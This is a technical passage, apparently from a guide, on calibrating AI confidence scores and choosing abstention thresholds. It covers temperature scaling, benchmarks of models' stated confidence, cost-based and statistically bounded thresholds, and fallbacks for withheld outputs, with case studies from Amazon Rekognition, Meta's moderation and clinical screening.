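Neural networks often return scores that are too high, an observation Khaitan and colleagues trace to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) by Guo and colleagues. A simple correction is temperature scaling, which divides the numbers going into softmax by a constant, the temperature T. A T above 1 brings the shares closer together. With a T of 2, the earlier numbers 3, 1 and 0 become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the largest share falls from 0.84 to 0.63. The same class still has the largest share, so accuracy does not change.

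To choose T, developers need examples with known answers that they did not use for training. They try different values and keep the one that gives the right answers the highest probability overall. Phalod set aside 20% of the examples in each test for this, with a minimum of 50. The chosen value suits only inputs like the examples used to choose it.

Temperature scaling cannot improve the ranking of a two-class model's outputs. With two classes, the winning share depends only on d, the gap between the two numbers:

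score = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)).

When every gap is divided by the same T, a letter with a larger gap still scores higher, so the order of the letters and the AUROC stay the same. In the invented service, a T of 2 would lower the headache letter's score from 0.84 to 0.70. It would also lower a score of 0.95 to 0.81, so a threshold of 0.81 would accept the same 7,000 letters, including the same 70 errors, as a threshold of 0.95 did before.

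With three or more classes, changing the temperature T can change which photographs get the higher confidence scores. Suppose a network returns 10, 8 and 0 for one photograph and 3, 0 and 0 for another. With a T of 1, their top probabilities are 0.88 and 0.91, so the second photograph scores higher. With a T of 2, they are 0.73 and 0.69, so the first scores higher. Developers choose T to improve the probabilities without regard to the ranking, so the ranking can get better or worse.

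Zollo and colleagues' results show the same limit for another correction, isotonic regression, which replaces each score with a value from a rising step function. Applied to token probabilities, it cut the ECE from 0.197 to 0.069, but the AUROC fell slightly, from 0.655 to 0.647, probably because scores on the same step become tied.

### What recent models state

ffrench-Constant and colleagues built ConfidenceBench to test stated confidence in 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It has 200 private multiple-choice questions, 50 each on spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact words of well-known books, and facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered every question three times.

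The main measure was the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and the score reflects both calibration and ranking ability. A model that guessed at random and always stated 25% would score about 0.19.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both scoring 0.103. Gemini answered more questions correctly (83%, against Claude's 76%), but Claude's expected calibration error (ECE) was slightly lower. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367. It answered 55% of the questions correctly, and its stated confidence was either about 25% or more than 80% on nearly all of them.

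The one human tester scored 0.105 with internet access and a minute per question, but one volunteer is too few to represent people in general. Newer models have also replaced most of those tested.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested more recent models on work closer to a real product. One model from each of six companies searched a folder of invented financial documents and answered 41 questions, three times each. With every answer, each model had to give a confidence from 0 to 100 and list the files it had used. In one condition the folder held only the documents needed for the answer, and in the other it also held many irrelevant ones.

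With only the needed documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 answers a confidence score of at least 90. The scores averaged 98.5, but 83% of the answers were right. Adding the irrelevant documents hardly changed this. The model gave 118 answers a score of 90 or more, with an average of 98.4, and 81% of those answers were right.

The confidence scores from Anthropic's Fable 5 were closer to its actual accuracy. When it was given only the needed documents, 95% of the answers it scored at 90 or more were right, and their average stated confidence was 94.5. When irrelevant documents were included, 89% were right, and the average was 93.5.

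The audit's counts can also be used to calculate what a threshold of 90 would have done in the harder condition, if answers without a numerical confidence are treated as withheld.

| Model | Wrong among all answers | Coverage at a threshold of 90 | Accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 21% | 96% | 19% |
| Fable 5 | 22% | 66% | 11% |
| GLM-5.3 | 20% | 69% | 8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 26% | 62% | 7% |
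| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 33% | 84% | 20% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 26% | 82% | 22% |

The threshold would have made almost no difference for GPT-5.6-sol. For Qwen3.8-Max, which made more errors, it would have withheld 27 of the 32 wrong answers along with 20 right ones. A less accurate model with a more informative score can therefore be safer behind a threshold, if someone can deal with the withheld answers.

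These figures are rough because they come from only 41 questions and the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong for their wording, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". The true gap between GPT-5.6-sol's confidence and its accuracy is therefore probably smaller than the reported 16 points. Sánchez found that confident errors remained common under every scoring method, though their exact share varied. The audit does not rank the models.

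### When models are underconfident

The same audit included an easier test, in which models read values from charts. GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence stayed near 98 on both tests while its accuracy changed. On the chart test, it stated an average confidence of 98 and was right 97% of the time, so this test alone would have made it look almost perfectly calibrated. Fable 5 also got 97% right but stated an average confidence of 89, so it was underconfident.

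Michael and colleagues found this pattern in a preregistered study of 11 models, including o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using six sets of questions. Overall, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on difficult logic questions but underconfident on easier science and reading questions. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and it also appears in people.

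To vary the difficulty without changing the type of question, the researchers asked the models to predict a person's age at death from their sex and current minimum age. The models also had to give the chance that the prediction would be correct to within a certain number of years, which the researchers checked against US life tables. Stated confidence rose as the range widened, but by less than the true chance did. For predictions within one year, stated confidence averaged 34% and the true chance was 10%. Within 20 years, the figures were 81% and 92%.

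Some newer models are underconfident, while others are overconfident. *Frontier models need only one text* (November 2026) tested whether models could name the author of a piece of writing. The Claude models' stated confidence was lower than their accuracy. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's stated confidence averaged 43%, but it was right only 5% of the time. It named the wrong person with a stated confidence of 80% or more in 5.1% of its answers, compared with 0.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

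On ConfidenceBench, too, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. The strongest models often stated 25% confidence for the facts they could hardly know, but guessed right far more often than that. Underconfidence is usually less dangerous than overconfidence, but it creates extra work. If the invented letter service lowered all its scores without moving the threshold, nurses would have to read more correctly labelled letters.

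### Overconfidence in a model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They ran six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. They placed each possible answer either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's message, then asked for the model's confidence in it.

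The models gave the same answers higher scores when the answers appeared in the model's own turn than when they came from the user. The average difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for phrases such as "very high". GPT-5.2's differences were smaller, at 8, 11 and 22 points. The scores for a question's four options should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged at least 198% when the answers appeared as the model's own and at least 135% when they came from the user.

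This suggests a simple correction. A product can copy the model's answer into a new user message and ask the model how likely the answer is to be right. In the experiments on the six models, this lowered the ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on the method. However, the study measured calibration and average confidence. If the change lowers the scores of right and wrong answers equally, it would not help a threshold separate them.

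### How training distorts stated confidence

The same study compared each model before and after it was trained to follow instructions. This training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average but raised the ECE of the answer probabilities by 0.13. Putting the question in a chat format added another 0.03, so most of the increase in ECE came from the training.

Part of this training uses human preferences. People choose the better of two answers, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the main model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Leng and colleagues that reward models often score confident answers highly whether or not they are correct, so the main model learns to sound confident. They also cite research which found that preference training can concentrate probability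 on one answer, which raises token probabilities too.

Developers often train reasoning models on problems with known answers, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains that this right-or-wrong grading encourages a model to guess when it is uncertain, much as accuracy-only tests do. The reward also ignores stated confidence, so a wrong answer gets 0 whether the model stated it at 99% or 30%.

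*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports how confidence changed as Qwen3-8B was trained on mathematics problems. The model became more accurate, but its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, even when its answers were wrong. The variance of the scores also fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, which makes them harder to separate with a threshold.

Developers can add a penalty for bad calibration to the training reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* describes a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty based on the stated confidence. If the penalty is the Brier score, (p − y)², and a model is right 60% of the time on some type of question, its average penalty is 0.40 when it states 100% and 0.24 when it states 60%. Stating 60% gives the lowest average penalty, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right.

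The design of the penalty can make a model overconfident or underconfident. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained models with some rewards that favour overconfidence and others that favour underconfidence, and the models tended to err in the direction their reward favoured. A reward that favours underconfidence could produce underconfidence like that of the Claude models, though none of these studies tested that explanation.

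Improving calibration can also reduce accuracy, as happened with existing methods in the experiments on Qwen3-8B. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) suggests that part of the difficulty comes from having the model write its confidence as text, since the written numbers tend to cluster around a few values. Its method trains a separate numerical readout, and both accuracy and calibration improved in the two areas tested.

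## Setting the threshold

The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong output does compared with a withheld one. In the hypothetical letter service, a wrong label can delay a patient's treatment, and a withheld letter takes up a nurse's time. If the service can put a number on each harm, it can find the threshold with a short calculation.

### Chow's rule

Let p be the chance that an output is right, E the cost of accepting a wrong output and R the cost of withholding an output. Accepting costs (1 − p) × E on average, because the service pays E only when the output is wrong. Withholding always costs R. Accepting is therefore cheaper when (1 − p) × E < R, which rearranges to

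p > 1 − R / E.

The rule is named after C. K. Chow, who published *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* in 1970. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, call his work foundational for selective classification, the study of when a classifier should withhold its answer.

If a wrong label costs the hypothetical service an average of 50 units and a nurse's review costs 3, the threshold is 1 − 3/50 = 0.94. Of the thresholds in the earlier table, 0.95 is the closest to this value and has the lowest cost.

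| Threshold (invented figures) | Wrong among accepted | Cost of errors | Letters reviewed | Cost of reviews | Daily total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 30,000 | 0 | 0 | 30,000 |
| 0.80 | 270 | 13,500 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 16,500 |
| 0.95 | 70 | 3,500 | 3,000 | 9,000 | 12,500 |

These totals assume that the nurses make no mistakes. Having them read all 10,000 letters would cost 30,000, the same as having them read none.

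Chow's rule depends only on the error rate among letters near the threshold. Using the error rate across all accepted letters could have led to the wrong threshold. At 0.80 that rate is 3%, below the 6% at which a review pays for itself, but it averages very safe letters with much riskier ones. Among the 2,000 letters that score between 0.80 and 0.95, 10% of the labels are wrong, so accepting one costs 5 on average, while reviewing it costs 3.

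The best threshold depends on the costs. If a review cost 6, the threshold would fall to 0.88, and a threshold of 0.80 would be cheaper than 0.95 (19,500 a day against 21,500). The error cost of 50 also averages two very different errors. If an urgent letter marked routine cost 200 and a routine letter marked urgent cost 10, the rule would give a threshold of 0.985 for "routine" labels and 0.70 for "urgent" ones. The headache letter, labelled "routine" with a score of 0.84, would go to a nurse, while an "urgent" label with the same score would be accepted without review.

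The p in the rule is the true chance that the model's label is right, so a team can compare it directly with a confidence score only if the scores are calibrated. If they aren't, the team can use letters whose correct labels are known to find the score at which about 6% of the model's labels are wrong.

Geifman and El-Yaniv object that in many applications nobody can sensibly quantify the harm of each kind of mistake. Their example is a car that hands control back to its driver. Its developer would have to put a number on both a driving error and an unnecessary handover. They prefer to set a target error rate for accepted outputs and then accept as many outputs as the target allows. A target is easier to explain to a hospital board, but choosing one still means weighing errors against reviews. Raising the letter service's threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 avoids 200 errors and adds 2,000 reviews,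 so it makes sense only if avoiding one error is worth at least ten reviews.

### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among accepted outputs against coverage for every possible threshold. The earlier table of coverage and error rates gives three points on the invented service's curve. The better the scores rank outputs, the more steeply the curve falls as coverage shrinks. The area under the curve, often written AURC, summarizes the curve in one number, and lower is better.

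The curve can be used to compare two scores at the same coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv did this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into classes. At 60% coverage, about 10% of the accepted answers were wrong with the highest softmax share as the score. More than 20% were wrong with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answer varies.

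Comparing products at different coverages can mislead. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Of all questions, the first model answers under 5% correctly and 0.05% wrongly, while the second answers 72% correctly and 8% wrongly. We can't tell from these figures which model is better at deciding when to answer, since the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

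Some developers train a language model to decline questions without an external threshold. Such a model occupies a single point on the plot, and the team can move it only by training the model further. Zhang and colleagues compared one such model, TruthRL, with ordinary models behind a threshold at the same coverage. TruthRL made fewer errors because it was better at answering questions, but it was no better at choosing which to decline. The original model would have got wrong 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined, compared with 84.6% of those declined using a threshold on semantic entropy. This favours training a model for accuracy and keeping a separate threshold that staff can adjust.

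There is also a limit to how good the curve can be. Heng and Soh derive it from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about choosing between two hypotheses. The best score for an input x is any number that rises with

p_c(x) / p_w(x),

where p_c(x) measures how common such inputs are among the model's right outputs and p_w(x) how common they are among its wrong ones. No other score gives a lower accepted error rate at the same coverage. The highest softmax share reaches this limit if it equals the true chance of being right for each individual input. An ECE of 0 is a weaker condition, as the earlier example of a service that scored every letter 0.94 shows.

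### What a labelled sample can prove

A team can only estimate the true curve from a sample of outputs that people have checked, and the error rate in a sample can be lower than the true rate by luck. Suppose nurses label 1,000 test letters for the invented service. At a threshold of 0.95, the service accepts its own labels for 700 of the letters, and 7 of those labels are wrong, an error rate of 1%.

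To allow for luck, the team can ask how high the true accepted error rate b could be before a result this good became unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the b that solves

Σ C(700, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(700 − j) = 0.05, summed over j from 0 to 7.

The left side is the chance of seeing seven or fewer errors in 700 letters. The solution is about 1.9%, so the sample supports a claim of "below 1.9%" but not "below 1%". The bound would fall below 1% only if no more than two of the 700 labels were wrong. Even checking a full day's 7,000 accepted letters and finding 70 wrong would give a bound of about 1.2%. A team therefore has to set its target somewhat above the error rate it expects.

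This calculation holds for one threshold that the team picked before looking at the results. If the team tries 20 thresholds on the same 1,000 letters and keeps the one that looks best, it will tend to pick one where the sample happened to contain few errors. Each of the 20 bounds has up to a 5% chance of being too low, and the chance that at least one is too low can be much higher. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by 20 and calculate each bound so that it has at most a 0.25% chance of being too low. The bound for 7 errors in 700 then rises to about 2.6%.

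### Two procedures for choosing

Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 procedure reduces this penalty by testing few thresholds. It requires a target error rate, a permitted chance of failure (δ) and labelled examples not used to train the model.

1. Sort the examples by confidence score.
2. Use the score of the middle example as a trial threshold, and count the accepted examples and the errors among them.
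3. Calculate the upper bound as above, with δ divided by the total number of trials.
4. If the bound is below the target, try a lower threshold, halfway down the remaining examples. If it is not, try a higher one.
5. Repeat until the search has narrowed to a single example, then return its score as the threshold, together with its bound.

Each trial halves the list, so 1,000 examples need only ten trials. In the letter service, with a δ of 5%, each trial would get 0.5%, and the bound for 7 errors in 700 would be about 2.4%.

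Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on the small photographs described earlier, using about 5,000 labelled images and a δ of 0.1%. They set six targets from 1% to 6%, and the error rate on separate test images stayed below the calculated bound each time. With a target of 2%, the network answered 84.7% of the test images and got 1.5% of those answers wrong. They warn that the final bound can be far from the target if the scores rank outputs badly, so a team has to check the bound as well as the threshold.

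Dong and Shinnou (2026) apply the same idea to language models in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. They fix a list of K thresholds before seeing any labels. For each threshold, they count the accepted answers and the errors, then calculate the same exact bound with δ/K in place of δ. Among the thresholds whose bounds meet the target, they choose the one that accepts the most answers. If none does, they report that the target is unattainable.

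The choice of bound can determine whether a threshold is found at all. Dong and Shinnou also tried Hoeffding's formula, which is easier to calculate but looser. For 7 errors in 700, it gives an upper bound on the error rate of about 5.6%, compared with 1.9% for the exact bound. They split the data from TriviaQA, which contains general-knowledge questions, at random 100 times and looked for a threshold that met a 5% error target. For six of the seven models, Hoeffding's formula found none in any split. The exact bound found one in every split for four models, but in only one split for the weakest. With a 10% target, the exact bound always found one, and on average 8.6% to 9.2% of the accepted test answers were wrong.

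Dong and Shinnou did not quite follow the theorem's procedure in their experiments. They tested every score in the sample as a threshold without dividing δ, reasoning that the error rate moves almost steadily with the threshold. Leaving δ undivided normally requires testing thresholds in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure, but the published algorithm continues to the end and keeps the last threshold that passes.

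The guarantee also has a gap. It limits how often the procedure returns a bad threshold across all samples, including those where the result is "unattainable", which counts as a success. With a 5% target on a set of common-sense questions, one model, Vicuna-13B, passed in 14 of the 100 splits, and in those 14 its error rate on the test questions averaged 5.5%. A team that barely passes a strict target after many attempts has probably been lucky.

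### What conformal methods promise

Conformal methods use a labelled sample to produce a guarantee without assuming anything about how the model works. They do assume exchangeability, meaning that the labelled examples and the future ones come from the same source and could have arrived in any order. A new printed referral form breaks this assumption, and a change in the model or its settings can too. Dong and Shinnou's method makes the same assumption.

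Conformal prediction, in its basic version, returns a set of labels that contains the right one at least, say, 95% of the time. If a product sorts letters as "urgent" or "routine", a clear letter might get one label and a doubtful one both. The product could send the letters with both labels to a nurse and handle the rest alone, but the 95% applies to all letters together. If 30% of letters got both labels, those sets would always contain the right answer, so all the errors would fall among the other 70%. The error rate among the letters the product handled alone could then be 5/70, or about 7%.

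Conformal risk control extends the guarantee to the average of other losses, as long as a stricter threshold can never increase the loss. The share of all letters that the service both accepts and gets wrong meets this condition. The error rate among accepted letters does not, because a slightly stricter threshold can withhold a correct label and raise the rate from 7 errors in 700 accepted letters to 7 in 699. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that without this condition, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible value.

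*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantees to losses like this one and applies them to an image classifier that can withhold answers. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) finds that a team considering more thresholds needs a larger sample for the same reliability.

A threshold chosen on a sample can miss its target error rate even with ideal data. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, examined a published rule that takes the most permissive threshold that passes a test on the sample. They constructed a simple case with 25 labelled examples and a target of 20%, where an exact calculation gave an accepted error rate of 20.8%. The excess is small, but it disproves the claim that the rule always meets its target.

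Wang and colleagues' method starts from a cautious threshold certified on separate data, then relaxes it by a limited amount. With this guarantee, models answer far fewer questions. On common-sense questions with a target error rate of 20%, one 32-billion-parameter model answered 77.5% under the new method and got 7.8% of those wrong. Under the older rule, it answered nearly all of them and got 16% wrong, still below the target. On TriviaQA, a smaller model answered 0.4% of questions under the new method and 34.7% under the older rule. An existing method, Learn then Test, accepted more answers than the new one in 51 of 60 comparisons.

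The methods also differ in what they guarantee. If many hospitals each drew their own sample and set their own threshold, a conformal guarantee would limit their average error rate, but any one hospital could do worse. The bounds from Geifman and El-Yaniv and from Dong and Shinnou would limit how many hospitals exceed the target error rate, which is more useful to a hospital that will set its threshold only once.

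### The Laya study

In *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor*, Nandakishore (2026) tested what happens when a team picks a threshold in the ordinary way, without an upper bound. Laya Typed-Decisions is a small open model that takes a case, such as an invoice or a security alert, and answers set questions about it with a probability for each option. The benchmark has 400 test cases with five questions each. Nandakishore preregistered the main analysis, fixing the methods, the list of thresholds and a 10% target for the accepted error rate before fitting anything to the test data.

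As released, the model was underconfident. It answered 76.7% of the questions correctly, with an average confidence of 55.3%. The released settings use temperatures between 1.25 and 1.98, which lower confidence scores that needed to be raised. Nandakishore fitted a single temperature of 0.469 on half of the test cases. On the other half, the calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.204 to 0.037. Ranking ability changed little, with the AUROC rising from 0.766 to 0.780.

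The preregistered plan based the threshold on whichever of six corrections fitted the first half best, rather than on that temperature. Isotonic regression, the most flexible of the six, fitted best. The threshold was then set to the lowest value on the list that kept the error rate in the same half at or below 10%. Nandakishore ran the whole procedure twice, once on the released model and once on a copy he retrained with a cleaner separation between training and test data.

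| Model | Threshold | Error rate when choosing | Error rate on new cases | Coverage on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 0.70 | 9.2% | 14.0% | 67% |
| Retrained copy | 0.75 | 8.7% | 10.3% | 58% |

The released model and the retrained copy both missed the target. The released model's miss is clear because its 95% interval, 11.4% to 16.9%, excludes the target. The copy's miss could be chance, since its interval, 8.6% to 12.4%, includes the target. The scores were still useful, because accepted answers were right more often than the same number picked at random, by 6.5 percentage points for the released model and 7.6 for the copy.

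A later analysis traced the larger miss to using the same 1,000 answers twice. The flexible correction had overfitted to those answers and pushed the wrong ones below the threshold, which made the error rate look lower than it was. The new cases were no harder, since the error rate with the original ranking and the same coverage was 14.3% in the first half and 12.7% in the second.

Two simple changes would have helped. One was to use the single temperature, with which a threshold of 0.75 gave an error rate of 9.4% in the first half and 10.0% in the second. The other was to require the 95% upper bound on the error rate to meet the target. This would have ruled out the threshold of 0.70, whose bound was already 11.6%, and selected 0.80, which had an error rate of 10.1% on new cases. Nandakishore also suggests fitting the correction on one part of the labelled data and choosing the threshold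 on another.

The study contains other warnings for anyone choosing a threshold:

- A threshold of 0.70 on the model's original scores would have accepted only 19% of the answers, with 0.5% wrong. The number means nothing apart from the scores it was chosen for, so a team has to choose again when the model changes.
- The average hid differences between types of work. Among accepted answers, 14.7% were wrong on security incidents and 8.6% on invoices.
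- Accepting a case only if all five answers passed left 11 of 200 cases.
- On 120 claims about documents unlike the benchmark's, accuracy fell to 62%, and no threshold reached the 10% target without withholding everything.

The labels limit what we can conclude from these results. Another AI model produced the benchmark's answers, and it agrees with itself only about 73.5% of the time, so an "error" here is a disagreement with that model. The misses also come from small samples of 200 and 240 cases, and might not have occurred with larger ones.

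### Amazon Rekognition and the 80% default

Many teams never choose a threshold, because the software comes with one. *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes a July 2018 test of Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition service, by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU built a database of 25,000 public arrest photographs and searched it for every member of Congress, using Amazon's default settings. The service falsely matched 28 members with people who had been arrested. Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress.

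The default confidence threshold was 80%. Amazon replied that this suits photographs of hot dogs, chairs and animals but not identifying individuals, according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018). A spokesperson said Amazon advises police to use at least 95%. Matt Wood, a manager at Amazon's cloud division, then recommended 99% in a blog post. Amazon reran the test on a larger dataset and reported no misidentifications.

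The ACLU had shown the results a customer gets with the default settings, and Amazon had shown that the false matches depended on the threshold. But this kind of test can count only false matches. Its designers expected no member of Congress to be in the database, so a threshold too high to match anyone would also have scored perfectly. A police force that raises its threshold from 80% to 99% will miss more of the people it is looking for, and a test with no true matches cannot measure how many.

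A recommended threshold also protects people only if the customer sets it. Amazon's spokesperson told Axios, for *Why it matters* (2018), that people should use the results to inform their own judgement, not to make fully autonomous decisions. That leaves the officer to catch wrong matches, and an officer who has just seen a "match" may not judge it independently.

### Meta's higher bar for removals

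In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would require much higher confidence before its filters took down posts, according to the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*. A higher threshold for automatic removal means the filters mistakenly remove fewer harmless posts but also leave up more posts that break the rules.

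According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of posts a day in December 2024 and estimated that 10% to 20% of those removals were mistakes. It then raised thresholds, added layers of review in some cases and turned off some automated systems. For less serious violations, it relied more on users' reports. By the end of March it had halved its mistakes in the United States, and *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%.

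The other kind of error rose somewhat. Meta estimates prevalence, the share of what people see that breaks its rules. In the first quarter, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes. Meta called the increase small, though it is roughly 30% to 50% in relative terms. The prevalence of bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March.

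Meta's later figures depend heavily on what it divides the number of mistakes by. For the third quarter of 2025 it reported an "enforcement precision" of about 90%, according to Social Media Today, so about one removal in ten was still wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Both can be true, because the second figure is a percentage of hundreds of billions of posts, most of which nobody would want to remove.

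Meta's weekly enforcement mistakes worldwide fell by more than 90% between January and the third quarter, according to Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*. The share of removals that were wrong fell much less, from 10–20% to roughly 10%. If Meta measured both in the same way, the number of removals must have dropped by about 80% or more. Most of the improvement would then have come from removing less content rather than from removing it more accurately.

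Reports since then describe both kinds of error. *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) covers a finding by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that automated moderation was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and that AI often handled the appeals too.

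Neither report isolates the effect of the threshold. Meta changed several parts of its enforcement at once, and the system that bans accounts may use different thresholds from the one that removes posts. Meta's measurements have also changed. It attributed a further rise in prevalence in the third quarter of 2025 largely to changes in how it trained its reviewers, and it has said that its next reports will use AI to measure prevalence. To isolate the threshold's effect, Meta would have to apply the old and new thresholds to the same posts and have people check the posts where the results differ.

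## What to do with withheld outputs

At a threshold of 0.95, the invented letter service withholds 3,000 letters a day and needs a fallback for each. A product can show nothing, ask the user, apply a fixed rule, stop what it is doing, or get another answer from a stronger model or a person. Whether a fallback is safe depends mostly on what happens to the case in the meantime.

### Fallbacks that need no second answer

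Showing nothing is safe when it leaves people no worse off than they would be without the product. A hiker whose app can't name a plant can still use a field guide. Showing nothing is unsafe when people take it to mean that nothing is wrong. If a hospital monitor suppressed every alarm with a low confidence score, nurses would assume that a patient with no alarms was stable. The letter service has the same problem if clinics work from a list of labelled letters, because the list would omit unlabelled ones.

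Asking the user works when the user knows the answer and has time to give it. Someone dictating a message can say which of two names they meant, but a patient who asks an app about a rash can't supply the diagnosis. A question can also bring in information that the input lacks. If a doctor leaves a patient's jaw pain out of a referral letter, neither a stronger model nor a nurse can learn about it from the letter, so the doctor has to be asked.

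A fixed rule gives every withheld case the label whose errors do less harm. ChatGPT, for example, defaults to its under-18 version when it is not confident about a user's age, according to OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction*. The age-prediction model began rolling out in January 2026 and uses signals such as how long an account has existed and when its owner is active, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

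This default burdens adults when the system is unsure of their age. To leave the teen version, they have to prove their age to an outside company, in some cases with an official ID or a selfie video, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*.

The default also has to protect users in practice, since a teenager whom the age model classifies correctly gains little if warnings never reach an adult. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert arrived. That is too few accounts to show how often alerts fail in general.

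The cautious rule for the letter service would treat all withheld letters as urgent. The patient with the headache would then be seen sooner. But up to 3,000 extra letters a day would join the urgent queue, many of them routine, and patients with real emergencies would wait longer.

Stopping the process is safe only if the process has a safe resting state. A factory robot can freeze until an operator arrives, but a car that stops in the fast lane creates a new danger, and an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Such systems need a planned way to reach safety, such as slowing down and pulling onto the shoulder, that works without the withheld output.

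### When withholding does harm

A withheld case usually waits for a person to review it, and the wait can do as much harm as a wrong answer. Suppose the nurses in the invented service can read 2,800 letters a day and the service withholds 3,000. The backlog grows by 200 a day. After four weeks it holds 5,600 letters, and a new arrival waits two days. That delay hardly matters for a routine letter, but the patient with the headache could lose their sight because of it.

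Nurses can reduce the harm caused by waiting if they first read the letters that mention dangerous symptoms, instead of reading in order of arrival. A larger team would also help. Without either, the service has to choose between a lower threshold and a longer queue. The cost of a review in Chow's rule then has to include the harm of waiting as well as the nurse's time.

Google faced a version of this problem in Thailand with a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed staff at 11 clinics. Nurses there already photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, whose reply could take weeks. With the model, a patient could get a result during the visit.

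The system did not grade photographs below a set quality, a cautious choice for a screening tool. In the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. Few clinics had a room that staff could darken properly, so many photographs came out dim or blurred. Slow internet connections made the queues longer.

Under the study's rules, patients whose photographs the system rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere. For someone with healthy eyes, that could mean a long journey and a day without pay. Nurses spent time retaking photographs and were frustrated when the system rejected ones they thought they could read. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because they expected the study to cause patients unnecessary hardship.

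Google later changed the fallback so that a specialist looked at the rejected images before anyone had to travel. The study did not measure whether patients' health suffered, and the model is now old. But the trouble came from what happened after a rejection, and tests of the model's accuracy on good photographs could not have shown that.

### Passing the case to a stronger model

A model cascade tries a cheap model first and pays for a better one only when it has to:

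1. A small model answers, and the product gets a confidence score for the answer.
2. If the score reaches the threshold, the product uses the answer.
3. If not, the product sends the original input to a larger model, which has its own score and threshold.
4. If the last model's score is also too low, the case goes to a person or another fallback.

Suppose the small model costs c per case, the large one costs C, and the product accepts a share a of the small model's answers. The average cost is

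c + (1 − a) × C.

The cascade's average cost per case is less than C, the cost of using the large model for everything, whenever a is greater than c/C. If the large model cost 20 times as much as the small one, the cascade would save money once the small model handled more than 5% of cases. At the letter service's coverage of 70%, the average cost would be 7 times that of the small model, instead of 20 times.

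Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, built a cascade of models to sort news headlines by what they implied for the price of gold. A small verifier scored each answer. The cascade accepted an answer from the cheapest model, GPT-J, if it scored at least 0.96. Otherwise it sent the headline to a second model, J1-L, with a threshold of 0.37. If that answer also fell short, the headline went to GPT-4.

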